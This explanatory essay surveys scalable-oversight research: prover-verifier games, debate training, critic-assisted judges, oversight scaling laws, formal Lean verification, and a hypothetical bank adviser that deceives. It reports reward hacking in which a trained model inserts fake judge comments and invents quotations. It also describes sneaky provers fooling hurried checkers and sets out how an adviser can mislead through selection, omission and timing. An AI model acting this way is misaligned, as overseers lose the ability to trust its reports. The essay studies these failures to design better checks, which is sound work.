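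Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under a time limit became more accurate on the helpful ones but less accurate on the sneaky ones, so training against a small model had also taught the prover to deceive hurried people. The helpful prover, trained to be clear as well as correct, solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer.

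A verifier that learns from examples has no proof of soundness, so researchers can only attack it and see how often it fails. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness as resistance to provers from the same family of models as the helpful prover, so their definition doesn't cover a much more capable deceiver.

Noga Amit and colleagues instead trained models to convince a fixed, human-written verifier. Suppose a model claims that 21 is the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462. A verifier could ask it for two multipliers, and the model could answer −3 and 7. The verifier then checks that 21 divides both numbers and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide 21, so it can't be larger than 21. If training goes badly, the model may fail to find the multipliers for a true claim, but it still can't get a false claim accepted.

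Nobody can write such a verifier for a question like whether a program does what its user described in plain English. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore let the verifier learn how to question the prover, and tested this with language models on code. They also found a flaw in the theory behind the game Kirchner and colleagues used, which is that the players can reach an equilibrium in which the verifier doesn't have a valid proof system.

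Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish between training a verifier to reduce its average error and training it to reduce its worst-case error. Worst-case training is safer against a deceiver, which would look for programs that the verifier misjudges, but in practice it covers only the worst case among the examples the developers have collected.

### What happens when a model trains against a weak judge?

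Training a stronger model with an AI judge gives the model many opportunities to discover the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge.

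The model played Alice, who solved a problem and tried to convince the judge. The judge voted eight times, and Alice's reward was the share of votes she won. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a short critique before the vote, and his reward was the share of votes Alice lost. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge, which is called reward hacking. She inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge or another debater. When training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of her solutions contained such comments. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

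With Bob, the impersonations disappeared, and the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without him. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Alice's accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two extra points because, on questions where nobody knows the answers, a developer couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall.

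This is some of the best evidence for debate as a training method, because the judge saw the whole problem and was less capable than the model it judged. But the difference in ability was small, and the judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems by itself.

Bob also learned to find fault with almost every solution, because he got more reward for attacking correct solutions than for confirming them, as his usual instructions told him to do. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote at such length that the judge sided with him on nearly every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

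The researchers then made the judge weaker by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solutions and falsely accusing her of misreading the question, which easily swayed the judge. When Alice could reply, her accuracy came close to the level she had reached with the stronger judge. The extra round helped most when the judge was least able to solve the problem alone.

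In a separate test, the researchers used the true answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict. Bob could learn to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The debate theorems assume that an opponent who knows where the error is can show it to the judge. This result is a reason to doubt that assumption when the judge is noisy or stubborn.

The judge's weaknesses were also easier to learn than mathematics. When Alice trained on only a fifth of the problems, her skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than the mathematical skill of the model trained on true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on every question, while each problem needs its own mathematics. A deceiver who found one such mistake could therefore use it on many questions.

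A similar 2026 experiment by Lennie Wells and colleagues was less encouraging. Alice's accuracy rose, but Bob increasingly won with spurious criticisms. Kenton and colleagues think the results differed because the model in Wells's experiment could already solve most of the problems, which led the researchers to restrict its reasoning. Nobody has yet tested that explanation directly.

Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction, since correct answers won more votes. They call this a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive might not change so easily.

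### When does a critic help the judge?

Elasky and colleagues tested models as critics without further training. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and another copy of that model said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then judged the solution. The judge saw the whole problem, so its only disadvantage was in ability. In the baseline, the judge heard only from the model that had produced the solution.

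The measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems each solved alone | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |
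| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

The Gemini result is encouraging because the judge could solve only one puzzle in eight but still gained 14 points. In the three pairs that improved, most of the benefit came from judges approving wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points.

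The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also largely stopped doing their own checking. The gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. It summarised the two sides' statements instead.

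Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues present theirs as a hypothesis. The whole gain came from the critic's opening statement, not from further rounds of argument. The experiment shows that a critic can help a weak judge catch a stronger model's mistakes, but the solutions were honest attempts, and a deceiver would try to choose errors that the critic misses.

### Human judges and a stronger model

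Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated obscure scientific and technological questions. One question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or focused on exploratory research. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and the judges answered the question before and after the debate.

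Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a separate group that heard from a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but with about 100 people in each experiment, 57.6 percent isn't clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing between two possible answers. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve.

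These judges were less capable than the debaters in general, but on many questions they mainly lacked a fact, so the study mixes the two kinds of disadvantage. It still shows that people will sometimes abandon a false belief after reading a debate, which judges must be able to do for debate to work.

The judges' confidence was a useful but limited guide to whether they were right. Carro and colleagues pooled two of the experiments and kept only the judgements in which people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. That left about 28 percent of the judgements, and a quarter of those were still wrong. Votes weighted by confidence were more accurate than individual judges, and their accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting the judges discuss the question brought no further improvement.

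AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. These results matter because people are too slow and expensive to judge most training debates, so developers would use AI judges instead.

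Enlarging panels of AI judges from three members to seven did not significantly change their final accuracy. The mix of models mattered more. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in seven-judge panels that combined different models, but slightly lowered it in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In those panels, a judge in the minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a judge with the wrong answer gave up theirs.

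### Does oversight fail as the gap grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, 2025) tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes with the difference in ability between the overseer and its adversary. They had many language models play four games in both roles, and rated each model's skill in each role on the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11.

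The researchers then compared skill in each game with general ability, measured by public ratings based on people's preferences between chatbots. They fitted lines to the results and used them to estimate how well an overseer could control an adversary with a general rating 400 points higher.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help the villagers find the one player working against them | 13.5% |
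| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

When the gap is this large, the estimate for debate suggests that the judge does little better than chance. Debate looks far safer than the other games because a judge who tosses a coin would be right 50 percent of the time, while an overseer who guesses in the other games almost never wins.

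These figures already account for help from intermediate models. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so four steps that each succeed 80 percent of the time will all succeed only 41 percent of the time.

The trends within each game are less discouraging for debate. More capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, the adversary gained more from extra ability than the overseer did, but mostly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

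Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their adversaries deceived only because they were prompted to, and that the games are much simpler than real oversight. The games also mix different kinds of disadvantage. Villagers in Mafia don't know who the enemy is, and in some debates the judge couldn't read the text under discussion. The percentages are best treated as a demonstration of the method, not as forecasts for superhuman AI.

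They also used a simple counting game to show when extra ability stops mattering. Two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who goes first can always win by making the total 1, then 6, 11, 16 and 21. If a weak player knows this and goes first, even a superintelligence can't win. A sound proof protects its verifier in the same way, but the judges in these experiments had no such strategy.

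### Do real judges behave like formal verifiers?

The verifier in sum-check reads a line such as 5X + 6, does some arithmetic and accepts or rejects. The prover can't sway it by sounding confident or writing in bold. The experiments show that real judges can be swayed. Alice gained votes by pretending to be the judge, Bob gained votes by writing more, and Gemma did much worse after reading a debate than before. Solutions that a model had optimised to fool a smaller model also fooled people who were checking mathematics in a hurry.

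A debater can also win by making the question harder to understand. On The Cognitive Revolution, Irving recalls that people in the OpenAI debates sometimes fooled the judge by moving the argument to points where everything was confusing. He also says that going beyond a couple of rounds has so far helped little in debates between models, although the original proposal described dozens. He concludes that existing experiments are far from testing how debate would work with very strong models.

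Defenders of debate can reply that in a good protocol the judge only has to answer one short, concrete question, such as whether 99 is prime, and never has to weigh a long, persuasive exchange.

Some of the evidence supports this. The image classifier did well when it only had to consider a few genuine pixels. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, useful critics gave the judge something definite to check, such as an input on which a program fails. An ordinary computer could run the program on that input, and then the critic's persuasiveness wouldn't matter. The word limits that stopped Bob from overwhelming the judge also fit the idea, though they limited how much he could write and not what the judge had to decide.

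One result seems to count against narrowing the judge's question. Kenton and colleagues asked Alice to write her solutions in short numbered steps that the judge could check one by one. Her accuracy peaked lower than with the ordinary format and then fell faster. They speculate that the format distracted her from the mathematics. But this version had no Bob to pick out a doubtful step, and the judge still had to rule on the final answer, so it tested tidier writing more than a narrower question.

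The judges in all three of the 2026 studies read the whole exchange and ruled on the original question. This can make the job harder than it is in the theoretical protocols. If Bob points out a real mistake in Alice's reasoning, her final answer might still be right, so the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. A judge who ruled only on the disputed step would only need to confirm the mistake. Guan and Hou did train models under rules that narrow the dispute, but those models never learned to play well.

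Narrow questions also help only if people answer them reliably. In his talk, Bowman asked whether there are topics or types of argument on which people keep making the same mistake, even after repeated correction. He said that such blind spots could undermine the whole approach, and that no established scientific field seems to cover the question.

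## Which of an adviser's claims can be checked this way?

Suppose a bank asks an AI adviser about a new payment program, and the adviser makes the five claims in the table below. The bank can use a checking protocol on a claim only if someone can state the claim exactly, the claim can be decomposed into subclaims whose answers settle it, and someone reliable can answer the final questions.

| Claim | Exact statement? | Decomposition? | Who answers the final questions? |
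|---|---|---|---|
| Settling the debts among these 13 banks takes at least 12 transfers | Yes | Yes, into the steps of a proof | A proof-checking program |
| The payment program never pays an invoice twice | Yes, once someone defines "invoice" and "twice" | Often, into claims about each part of the code | A proof-checking program, and people who check the definitions |
| Fraud losses will fall by 20 percent next year | Yes | Partly, into data and assumptions | Experts now, next year's accounts later |
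| The bank should buy the program | Only after the bank has stated its aims | Partly, into forecasts and priorities | Experts and the bank itself |
| The adviser isn't trying to favour the seller | Nobody knows how | None known | Nobody, at present |

### Mathematics is the best case

A mathematician writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* imagines receiving a proof by post from a stranger. Checking it by reading would take hours. If the stranger had written it in a formal language such as Lean, a program could check the logic, and the result wouldn't depend on who the stranger was.

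A proof is a fragile argument, but that isn't a problem here because the computer checks every step instead of a sample. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this. Reservoir, an index of Lean projects, lists a shared collection of proofs whose description says that "a careless or even adversarial agent cannot poison the library", because the kernel rechecks every contribution. This is true only if the kernel has no bug that an adversary could exploit. A cautious user can run the same proof through several independently written checkers. A public benchmark listed by Lean now compares such checkers.

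On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). About 42 percent of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three withdrawn papers came from a group without Lean proofs.

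The single error shared by the three papers fell among the results without a Lean proof, as one would expect, but this by itself is weak evidence that the formalised results are correct. More than half of the results had no Lean proof, so one error was likely to fall among them anyway. The better reason to trust the formalised results is that Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign.

The other results need expert readers. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of them to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven notable, only one of which had a Lean proof. In the same article, Alex Townsend of Cornell argues that OpenAI should have announced the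 verified manuscripts first.

### Does the formal statement mean what people think?

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that this statement is the one they care about.

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. Suppose an adviser formalises the conjecture as "for every number N, there are primes p and q above N that differ by at most 2". This version lets p and q be the same prime, so it requires only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago. Lean would rightly accept a short proof, and a careless reader would think the adviser had settled the conjecture.

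A deceiver that writes both the statement and the proof can put the lie in the statement. People who want a sound check should therefore write the statement themselves, or at least settle on it before they ask for a proof. They don't always do so. The research group Epoch AI recently assembled 68 open problems in Lean and had an AI formalise 18 of them. It points out that confidence in any solution depends on a correct formal statement, and warns that its own set may contain errors.

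Reading statements is still far less work than reading proofs. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) describes a 249-page document that OpenAI published in August 2026, containing ten results, each with a proof that a machine can recheck. Someone who only wants to know whether the results are true can skip most of those pages and read the ten formal statements and the definitions they use.

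But this reader would not learn whether the written arguments are right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it found the right factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and produced a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

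Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. In one place the paper states a stronger estimate than the matching Lean code proves, and in another the two use different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The Lean check supports the theorem, but anyone reusing a step from the paper has to check that step separately.

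### Programs and the trouble with "every input"

The claim that a program never pays an invoice twice covers every input the program might receive. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, uses claims about programs to argue that verification is not generally easier than generation. He thinks the intuition that it is easier comes from problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify by definition.

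His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, that is, eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. For instance, a program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, stopping at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes. Deciding whether it halts requires settling Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

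Several readers replied that nobody who delegates work has to judge every possible program. If a user asks an AI for a program that halts and it sends the one about Goldbach's conjecture, the user can ask for another. One reader compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is 6.0000001 inches tall, measuring it would be very hard, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Another reader added that the AI should send a proof with its program. The user then only has to check the proof, and can send it back if it is too hard to follow.

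Wentworth answered that this works poorly against an adversary, which would look for cases that fool both the user and the check. The user wouldn't know there was anything to send back.

Whether he is right depends on the check. If the bank accepts only programs that come with a valid Lean proof of a statement the bank wrote, an unclear program fails automatically, and asking again only takes time. If a reviewer decides by reading the code, each new request gives a deceiver another try. If one harmful program in 100 gets past the reviewer, the chance that at least one gets through in 50 attempts is about 40 percent.

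Another defence is to restrict the form of the answer. One commenter pointed out that most websites accept only a format simpler than web code, in which harmful instructions are much harder to write, instead of trying to work out whether a visitor's web code is harmless. The bank could likewise require every loop in the program to count down to zero, which makes it obvious that the loop ends. This rule would also exclude some good programs.

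Wentworth then said that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. A critic agreed that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to search everywhere, but said that confirming the flaw is usually easy once another AI points to it. He asked for an example of a flaw that people still struggle to recognise even after seeing it pointed out. He had looked at entries from a contest for malicious code that looks innocent, and found the malicious code easy to recognise once he was shown the trick.

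Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. For software, the critic has the better argument, because a doubter can run the attack and see whether it works, but with a recommendation there is usually nothing to run. Kenton and colleagues' experiments also give reason for caution, because their critic learned to recognise wrong solutions faster than it learned to convince the judge.

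A third reader objected that confirming flaws one at a time never shows that none are left, which is what the bank wants to know. To establish that, the bank needs either a proof that covers every input or an opponent that would have found and reported any remaining flaw.

Even a correct proof covers only what its definitions cover. Suppose a duplicate payment is defined as a second payment with the same invoice number, and the adviser proves that the program never makes one. A supplier then sends one bill twice, first as 1047 and later as 1047-A. The program pays both, and the proof is still correct. A deceiver who knew about this supplier could have suggested that definition.

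### Forecasts, recommendations and intentions

A forecast can be exact and still be hard to check in time. Next year's accounts will show whether fraud losses fell by 20 percent, but the bank has to decide now. Experts can examine the forecast's data and assumptions before the accounts are available, but the reliability of that check depends on how well they judge how far past cases apply.

Probabilities are even harder to check. If the adviser gives the new program a 5 percent chance of a major failure in its first year, and the real chance is 30 percent, there is still a 70 percent chance that no failure occurs and the adviser looks right. The bank could track the adviser's accuracy over many forecasts, but a deceiver can be accurate on all of them except the one that matters.

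A recommendation combines forecasts with aims. Suppose the program costs £2 million a year and the bank now loses £15 million a year to fraud. If the program cut those losses by 20 percent, it would save £3 million, for a net gain of £1 million. A 10 percent cut would save only £1.5 million, for a net loss of £500,000. The purchase breaks even at a cut of about 13 percent. The bank can check all of this with a calculator, so its experts need only judge whether losses will fall by more than that.

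The bank also has to supply its own priorities. If the program would put 40 people out of work, no expert can tell the bank how much money would justify that. The adviser can still influence the bank's answer by how it describes the choice.

Claims about the adviser's intentions fail even the first requirement. GKR could in principle prove what a particular model answered, but nobody knows how to translate "isn't trying to favour the seller" into a statement about the model's computation. The bank could substitute a claim about behaviour, such as that swapping the two sellers' names doesn't change the model's recommendation, and test it on as many cases as it likes. But a model that favours one seller's product for some other reason would pass, and so would one that recognises the test.

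### Misleading people with verified truths

A deceiver can mislead with only true statements by choosing which ones to make. Kovařík and Carey's debaters could win this way by revealing only irrelevant facts. An adviser can do the same even when a sound check confirms everything it states.

**Selection.** Suppose the bank is comparing programs A and B, and the adviser wants it to buy A. The adviser runs 100 tests, and A wins 30 while B wins 70. The adviser reports only the 30 that A won, with a proof of each result. If the bank believes these were the only tests, it will think A is clearly better, because if the programs were equally good, the chance of A winning all 30 would be less than one in a billion.

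OpenAI's release shows how much selection matters even when nobody is trying to deceive. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and that the company published the results it judged significant enough. These form 372 families of related results, or about nine for every 100 problems attempted. Readers can calculate this rate because OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts. Sutherland wants it to publish the unsolved problems too. Without them, outsiders can't see what kinds of problems the model fails to solve, however many of its proofs pass checking.

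**Omission.** The adviser proves that program A never pays the same invoice number twice and finishes every run within a second, but doesn't mention that A also sends customer records to the seller. Both proofs are valid, and the bank has no reason to doubt either.

**Timing.** On Monday the adviser learns that a cheaper program will go on sale next month. The bank signs its contract on Friday, and the adviser reports the news the following Monday. The report is true but comes too late to be useful. Publishers of true results can also choose when to release them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have wanted to draw attention away from a dispute over its Navier–Stokes proof, and that a display of mathematical ability could help its planned stock market launch. A Lean proof is no evidence for or against this speculation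 about motives.

The bank can prevent some of this by choosing the question itself. If it fixes the list of 100 tests in advance and asks for the total, the adviser can't leave out the losses. The answer "A won 30 of these 100" is then an exact claim about a computation. The bank can also ask for a proof that the program sends data only to addresses on an approved list. Both remedies work only if the bank has thought of the problem.

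It could also ask a catch-all question before signing, such as "Do you know anything that would change our decision?" But a "no" is a claim about what the adviser knows and considers relevant, and no protocol can check such a claim. A second AI could help only if it knows the omitted fact and chooses to mention it.

### Can checked answers replace a sincere adviser?

Here, an answer is warranted if the bank has good grounds for believing it whatever the adviser's motives are. An adviser is sincere if it is trying to tell the bank what the bank would want to know. Neither implies the other, because a deceiver's Lean proof still warrants belief in its theorem, and a sincere adviser can be wrong.

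OpenAI's earlier work shows the second possibility. In February 2026 the company published a model's attempts at ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI had been confident about one attempt that turned out to be incorrect. Such a mistake can happen without anyone lying, so the bank should want checkable arguments even from an adviser it trusts completely.

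A user doesn't need an adviser to be sincere if she knows exactly what to ask, needs only the answer, and can check it. For example, a mathematician can use a hostile AI to find out whether a conjecture is true if she writes the formal statement herself and runs the proof checker on a computer the AI can't tamper with.

The bank is in a weaker position, because it doesn't know all the questions it should ask. A sincere adviser would mention the supplier who sends bills twice, even if nobody had asked about invoice numbers, and would also say that the customer records are leaving the building. An insincere adviser can answer every question correctly and still let the bank make a bad decision.

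Checking can still reduce how much the bank has to take on trust. Once it has checked the code and the arithmetic, its decision depends mainly on whether fraud will fall by more than 13 percent and whether it has overlooked something important. It can hire its own experts to examine the fraud estimate, and use people or AIs with no connection to the adviser to search for omissions. This is safer than accepting the recommendation as a whole, but the questions that remain are often the ones where an adviser's superior knowledge would have been most useful.

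### When the adviser says it can't show its reasons

An adviser may say that it knows something but has no argument the bank could check. This could be true. People often recognise a bad deal before they can explain what is wrong with it, and an AI may rely on similar rules of thumb. But the adviser may also be withholding such an argument, and the bank can't easily check that none exists.

The simplest policy is to believe nothing without a checkable argument. A liar then gains nothing by claiming special insight, so the policy keeps soundness, but the bank loses every truth the adviser can't support. Mathematicians are treating one of OpenAI's claims similarly. The company says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, rests on a firm mathematical foundation. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five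 physicists decides what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that doubts will remain until people outside the committee are satisfied too. Waiting does little harm here, because the theory's predictions already match the data and most physicists assume it is sound.

Waiting for a claim to be checked before acting on it can do a lot of harm when the claim is a warning. Suppose the adviser says that the payment program will fail on launch day and that it can't explain why. Postponing the launch by a week to investigate would cost £100,000, and a failure would cost £10 million. If the investigation would prevent the failure, the bank should postpone whenever it thinks the warning has more than a 1 percent chance of being right. Refusing to believe the warning gives the bank no reason to think the launch is safe.

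But if the bank always postpones, the adviser can control it. A deceiver could block the program by repeating the warning every week, and a year of delays would cost £5.2 million. The bank could ask for something less than a full argument, such as an input on which the program will fail, and check it in minutes by running the program. If the adviser can't name such an input, the bank has to decide how far to trust the adviser.
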